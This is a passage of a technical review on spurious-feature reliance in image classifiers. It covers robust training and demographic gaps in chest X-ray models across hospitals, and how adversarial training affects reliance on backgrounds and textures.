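The Camelyon17 experiments above used training and test images from the same two hospitals and changed only the association between hospital and tumour. A new hospital can also have different scanners, stains and patients. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for such changes, has a version of Camelyon17 whose test images come from hospitals absent from training. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that an ERM network trained on about 302,000 small tissue images from this version was 96.6%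 accurate on new images from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on images from two other hospitals.

Group DRO gives no guarantee for a new hospital, because its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training groups. Treating each hospital as a group doesn't remove this limit. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) do this for chest CT scans in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, with a penalty that stops the group weights from collapsing. Their objective gives more weight to hospitals in the training data where the classifier does badly, but a hospital that supplied no training images is still outside the uncertainty set.

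In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefits of robust training carry over to new hospitals. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Boston to recognise fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any abnormality. The possible spurious features were age, race, sex, and the combination of race and sex. For each pairing of a recognition task with a feature, they used six training methods, each with 12 settings and three runs per setting, which gave 3,456 networks in total. The methods included ERM, group DRO, resampling and DANN. The last is an adversarial method that trains a second classifier to identify the patient's demographic group from the representation, and trains the representation to make this difficult.

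The main measure was the gap between demographic groups in the rate of the more harmful kind of error, such as missed disease. In Boston, the ERM networks' rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but the gaps between demographic groups were less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the positive correlation was weak. Another network, trained on X-rays from Stanford, had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, its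 rate of classifying sick patients as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The earlier two-feature model with harder aligned images shows how this can happen. In that model, which stands in for the first hospital here, a classifier with w = 0.125 used the spurious feature to reach 77.2% accuracy in every group. If the aligned images at a second hospital were as easy as the conflicting ones, the same classifier's accuracy there would be 89.3% in the aligned groups and 77.2% in the conflicting ones. A classifier that ignored the spurious feature would have a 15-point gap at the first hospital and none at the second. Choosing the classifier with the smaller gap at the first hospital would therefore mean choosing the one with the larger gap at the second.

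The results on model selection fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues found smaller average gaps at other sites when they chose the network whose representation contained the least decodable demographic information than when they chose the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gaps at other sites. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the evidence. The comparison covered only 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, which is too few to produce such values. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same results as separate data.

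These experiments measured errors and decodability. They didn't test how predictions change when only the spurious feature of an X-ray changes, so they don't directly show whether group DRO's reduction in reliance carries over. A gap in errors between patient groups can also have other causes, such as a disease that looks different in older patients.

### Does removing demographic information help?

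More recent work questions whether developers should try to remove demographic information, as DANN does. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that if a representation has the same distribution in two demographic groups, a classifier using it must diagnose the disease equally often in both. If the groups' true disease rates are π₀ and π₁, their error rates must satisfy

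e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

For example, if 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

Matching the distributions separately for patients with and without the disease avoids this problem. The match also still holds when disease rates change, provided that patients with the same label and demographic group look the same at both hospitals. A different scanner could make them look different. On Adult, a tabular dataset, Parikh and colleagues found that full matching increased the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79. Matching by label reduced the gap to 0.08, with an AUC of 0.86.

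This seems to conflict with DANN's good results, but Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information properly. They suggest that earlier benefits came from a side effect of this incomplete removal. Decodability scores can miss some of the information that remains. Yang and colleagues measured decodability with a linear classifier, but *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover some demographic information after what a linear classifier could use had been erased.

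Removing information about the hospital has also had limited success. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (2026) trained a pneumonia classifier on one source of X-rays and tested it on another. Learning the representation from several sites without disease labels raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.78. Adding adversarial training lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site from 98.9% to 85.0% (chance is 50%), but didn't reliably improve the AUC.

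Combining methods may work better, at least when the association changes but the images come from the same source. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, split the representation into one part for the disease and another for the spurious feature, and penalised statistical dependence between the two. Methods like this, combined with rebalanced training data, did better than rebalancing alone. Their comparison didn't include group DRO.

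### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining on much more data hasn't removed these problems. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models based on CLIP. All were worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. This suggests that they relied on the drain, although treated and untreated lungs may also look different. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model underdiagnosed disease in groups such as Black and female patients across five international datasets, and that the gaps between groups were larger than for radiologists.

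## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on spurious features?

Adversarial training probably doesn't reduce reliance on backgrounds, and in ResNets it often seems to increase it. It does seem to reduce reliance on texture. An adversarial attack changes an image so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training the network on attacked images. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, give the objective as

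min_θ E[ max_{‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε} ℓ(θ; x′, y) ],

where x′ is the attacked image and ε is the attack budget. The norm p determines what the budget limits. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel value by up to ε. An ℓ2 attack has a limit on the square root of the summed squared changes, and an ℓ1 attack has a limit on the sum of their sizes. For each image, training takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, staying within the budget, and then updates the parameters as usual.

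Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that adversarial training is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation. Unlike group DRO, it changes every image slightly but keeps each group's share of the training data the same. In Waterbirds, 95% of the attacked images would still show a bird on its usual background, because a small attack can't turn a forest into a lake. The method therefore needs no group labels, but it also doesn't weaken the association between bird and background.

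### Why attacks can make a spurious feature useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi show that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features in linear regression. Some researchers have argued that networks are vulnerable to attacks because they use spurious features, which would suggest that adversarial training reduces this reliance. In Moayeri et al.'s model, the output is a weighted sum of normally distributed core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about the output, so ordinary training with enough data gives them no weight.

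The strongest attack on a predictor with weights θ raises its absolute error on every example by exactly ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The mean squared error under attack is then

L(θ) = (1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack. Minimising L means compromising between accurate predictions and a small ‖θ‖_q.

For an ℓ2 attack, q is 2, and spreading the same total weight over more features makes ‖θ‖₂ smaller. If the model uses spurious features as well as core ones, the attacker has to divide the budget between them instead of using it all on the core features. For an ℓ∞ attack, q is 1, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, which spreading doesn't reduce. The attacker doesn't have to divide the budget in this case, because changing one feature leaves just as much room to change the others.

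For example, suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The output is the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the attack budget is 0.5. The table compares the loss of a predictor that uses only the core feature with the loss of one that weights the core feature 0.7 and the spurious feature 0.3.

| Attack | Core feature only | Both features |
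|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| ℓ1 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| ℓ2 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Using the spurious feature helps against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but not against an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, except in the last row, where the spurious feature's values are three times as large. A weight of 0.1 then has the same effect as 0.3 had before, so the weights add up to only 0.8 and an ℓ∞ attack of the same size does less damage.

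In simulations with two core and three spurious features, larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets led to more weight on the spurious ones. When the researchers weakened the spurious correlation, predictors trained on all features did worse than those trained only on the core features.

A spurious feature can also help a network resist attacks. The researchers gave small photographs a red or green tint that usually matched the label, then trained networks on them using standard training. Networks trained with a stronger association between tint and label were more accurate under attack, provided the test images had the same association. Their lead in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as without one.

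Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi acknowledge some limits of the theorem. It assumes that the core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, and it describes the ideal loss rather than training on a finite set of images. It also compares adversarial training with an ordinary predictor that ignores the spurious features completely. Ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds already rely on the background, so we can't conclude from the theorem whether adversarial training would make them rely on it more.

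### Tests on 20 ResNets

The same researchers tested 20 networks that others had trained adversarially on ImageNet. They used ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, one for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. For ImageNet-9, they used the networks' original outputs and measured the background gap. For Waterbirds, they trained a new last layer on the usual imbalanced training images and measured the accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting groups.

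| Test | ℓ2 networks with a larger gap than the ordinary network | ℓ∞ networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The gaps mostly grew with the budget. For the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, accuracy on ImageNet-9 was 18.9% lower, in relative terms, with random backgrounds than with backgrounds that matched the label. For the ordinary ResNet-50, it was 9.7% lower. ℓ2 training gave similar results on six other architectures. On one of these, a wider ResNet-50, some ℓ∞ networks had smaller gaps than the ordinary network, which the linear theory doesn't explain.

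These gaps could grow even if the background affected the scores no more than before, because adversarial training also makes networks worse at recognising objects. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% to 56.1%. Suppose the object adds 2 to the score for the right label, a matching background adds 0.5 and a conflicting one subtracts 0.5. If the score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the network is correct when the total is above zero, accuracy is 99.4% on matching backgrounds and 93.3% on conflicting ones, a gap of 6 points. If training halves the object's contribution, the accuracies become 93.3% and 69.1%, a gap of 24 points. The background now determines more answers, but swapping it still changes the score by 1. Comparing scores for the same object on two backgrounds, before and after adversarial training, would show whether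 the background's effect on the score had grown.

Tests that add noise to one region of an image give less consistent results. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had found earlier that adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of the groups they tested, and that the attack budget made little difference. In the study of 20 networks, however, this sensitivity fell further as the ℓ2 budget rose. ℓ∞ training also lowered it, but did not consistently lower relative core sensitivity, the version of the measure that keeps ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

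Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that the spurious features are effectively smaller when there are 1,000 labels, because a smaller change can make a background suit a different label. The theory predicts that ℓ∞ training increases reliance only on large spurious features. The new last layer needed to measure relative foreground sensitivity could also explain the difference.

### Photographs without the usual associations

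ObjectNet avoids the flaws of edited images by using real photographs of household objects, taken in people's homes with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs but leaves objects against their usual backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi divided each network's accuracy on each dataset by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C ratio was roughly the same for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower after adversarial training. They conclude that adversarial training does extra harm only when the spurious association is broken.

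Liu, Dong and colleagues' results make this contrast less clear. They trained newer architectures with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Each cell in the table lists the result for ordinary training first, then adversarial training. The ImageNet-C column shows a network's errors relative to those of an older network, not its accuracy. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs.

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C score | Stylized-ImageNet |
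|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% / 66.1% | 17.9% / 9.1% | 23.3 / 15.3 | 7.4% / 13.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% / 78.1% | 27.1% / 17.7% | 55.4 / 40.7 | 23.9% / 25.2% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% / 76.8% | 25.5% / 15.5% | 45.6 / 39.3 | 17.9% / 22.7% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% / 73.4% | 13.2% / 12.7% | 34.3 / 36.6 | 10.9% / 22.2% |

ImageNet-C scores fell for three of the four networks, even though this dataset keeps the usual associations. (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi left out weather effects, one of the four kinds of damage in ImageNet-C.) The ratio for ObjectNet is also a questionable measure, because it tends to be lower for any less accurate network. An ordinary VGG-19, an older network, was 72.2% accurate on ImageNet and 13.4% on ObjectNet, almost the same as the adversarially trained ResNet-152 (72.4% and 13.0%). At higher accuracy, though, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scored 2.3 points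 lower on ObjectNet than an ordinary ResNet-152 that did equally well on ImageNet.

ObjectNet varies viewpoints as well as backgrounds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds either. On ImageNet-V, which tests unusual viewpoints, the ConvNeXt-L's accuracy fell from 22.0% to 12.8% after adversarial training. Difficulty with viewpoints could therefore explain much of its drop on ObjectNet.

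Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used ordinary ImageNet photographs in *Spuriosity Rankings* and allowed for differences in overall accuracy. They had people identify which of one network's internal features respond to spurious features, such as the water around an otter. They then ranked the images within each label by how strongly each image activates those internal features. For each of 357 labels, they compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images.

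All 89 networks tested were less accurate when the spurious features were absent, by 10 to 30 points. Accuracy on the two sets of images rose together across networks, but adversarially trained networks did worse on the low-ranked images than this trend predicts. This shortfall is better evidence of increased reliance than the ObjectNet ratios. However, the network used for the ranking was itself a ResNet-50 trained with ℓ2 attacks, so the ranking may favour spurious features that such networks use.

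The training method affected the gap less than the label did, as the gap's variance was 3.1 times as large between labels as between networks. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues also retrained the last layers of five networks, including an adversarially trained one, on the 100 lowest-ranked training images for each label. This reduced the gap to below 5 points and lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

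### Less reliance on texture

Adversarial training does, however, reduce reliance on texture. All four networks in the table above did better on Stylized-ImageNet after adversarial training, despite doing worse on ImageNet. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also reports that adversarially trained convolutional networks rely much more on shape than on texture, and do better than ordinary ones on stylised images and silhouettes.

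A likely reason is that small changes to pixels can disrupt fine texture but can't hide a large area of sea or forest. Liu, Dong and colleagues gradually removed fine detail from images and found that adversarially trained networks needed less of that detail to classify an image correctly. Adversarial training may therefore reduce reliance on spurious features that a small attack can change while increasing reliance on those it can't.

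### When ℓ∞ attacks can reduce reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang find conditions under which training with ℓ∞ attacks improves accuracy on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. They use a model like the earlier one with two normally distributed features. To make the mathematics manageable, they replace adversarial training with a two-stage procedure. They fit a classifier to clean data, use it to attack the data once, and then fit a second classifier to the attacked data.

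A simplified calculation shows why the second classifier may rely less on the spurious feature. Suppose the core feature averages μ₁ in the direction of the right label. The spurious feature averages μ₂ in that direction for aligned examples and −μ₂ for conflicting ones. If a share ζ of the examples are aligned, its overall average is (2ζ − 1)μ₂. An ℓ∞ attack on a classifier that uses both features lowers both averages by ε. The smaller average loses a larger share of its value, so the spurious feature becomes relatively less useful if

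(2ζ − 1)μ₂ < μ₁.

| Aligned share, ζ | Core mean, μ₁ | Spurious mean, μ₂ | Core average, before and after | Spurious average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 0.9 / 0.7 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 1.6 |

With ε = 0.2, the attack halves the spurious average in the first row but lowers the core average by only a fifth. In the second row, the association is strong but the core feature is clearer, and the spurious average still falls by a larger proportion. In the last row, which repeats the values from the earlier bird example, the core average falls by a larger proportion. This matches Wang, Pan and Wang's finding that ℓ∞ attacks can help when the association is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate.

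ℓ2 attacks mostly lowered accuracy in their analysis. An ℓ2 attack changes the features in proportion to their weights, so it does more damage to whichever feature the classifier uses most.

Wang, Pan and Wang tested only linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, and left tests on real data to future work. Standard adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, gave a similar pattern to the two-stage version. But the theoretical results they plot use a budget of only 0.01, for feature means between 0.5 and 3, so they give little evidence about strong attacks. The analysis might explain why some of the ℓ∞ ResNets had smaller background gaps than ordinary networks, but it is hard to measure how separable the core and spurious features are in photographs.

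### One change for a whole environment

Adversarial training can target spurious features more directly if it applies the same change to many images. Xin and colleagues divide the training data into environments, such as photographs taken on grass or on snow, and compute one change for each environment instead of one for each image. A change chosen to raise the average loss across many photographs taken on grass is more likely to affect the grass they share than the different animals in them.

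The table gives test accuracy on coloured digits, where colour is the spurious feature, and on NICO, a set of photographs of objects in different settings.

| Training | Coloured digits | NICO |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Group DRO | 61.2% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial, one change per image | 57.9% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial, one change for all images | 58.7% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial, one change per environment | 68.4% | 72.6% |

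The change per environment helped considerably on coloured digits, but the half-point gain on NICO is smaller than the margin of error. Xin and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet-9 images whose backgrounds matched the label and tested them on images with random backgrounds, where accuracy was 72.6% with the new method and 71.9% with ERM. The method therefore has little demonstrated effect on reliance on spurious features in photographs, and it requires an environment label for every training image.

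### Newer models

Tests of reliance on spurious features seem to have fallen behind the networks that people now train adversarially. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes adversarial training of CLIP models on DataComp-1B, a huge collection of images and captions from the internet. The evaluation covers performance on clean images and resistance to attacks, neither of which measures reliance on backgrounds.

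The ResNet results may not apply to vision transformers. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' comparison, the ViT-B lost only half a point of accuracy on ObjectNet after adversarial training, while the ResNet-50 lost almost nine. They suggest that attacked images act as extra training data for vision transformers, which build in fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. But the normally trained ViT-B was much less accurate on ObjectNet than the normally trained ResNet-50, so its accuracy had less room to fall.
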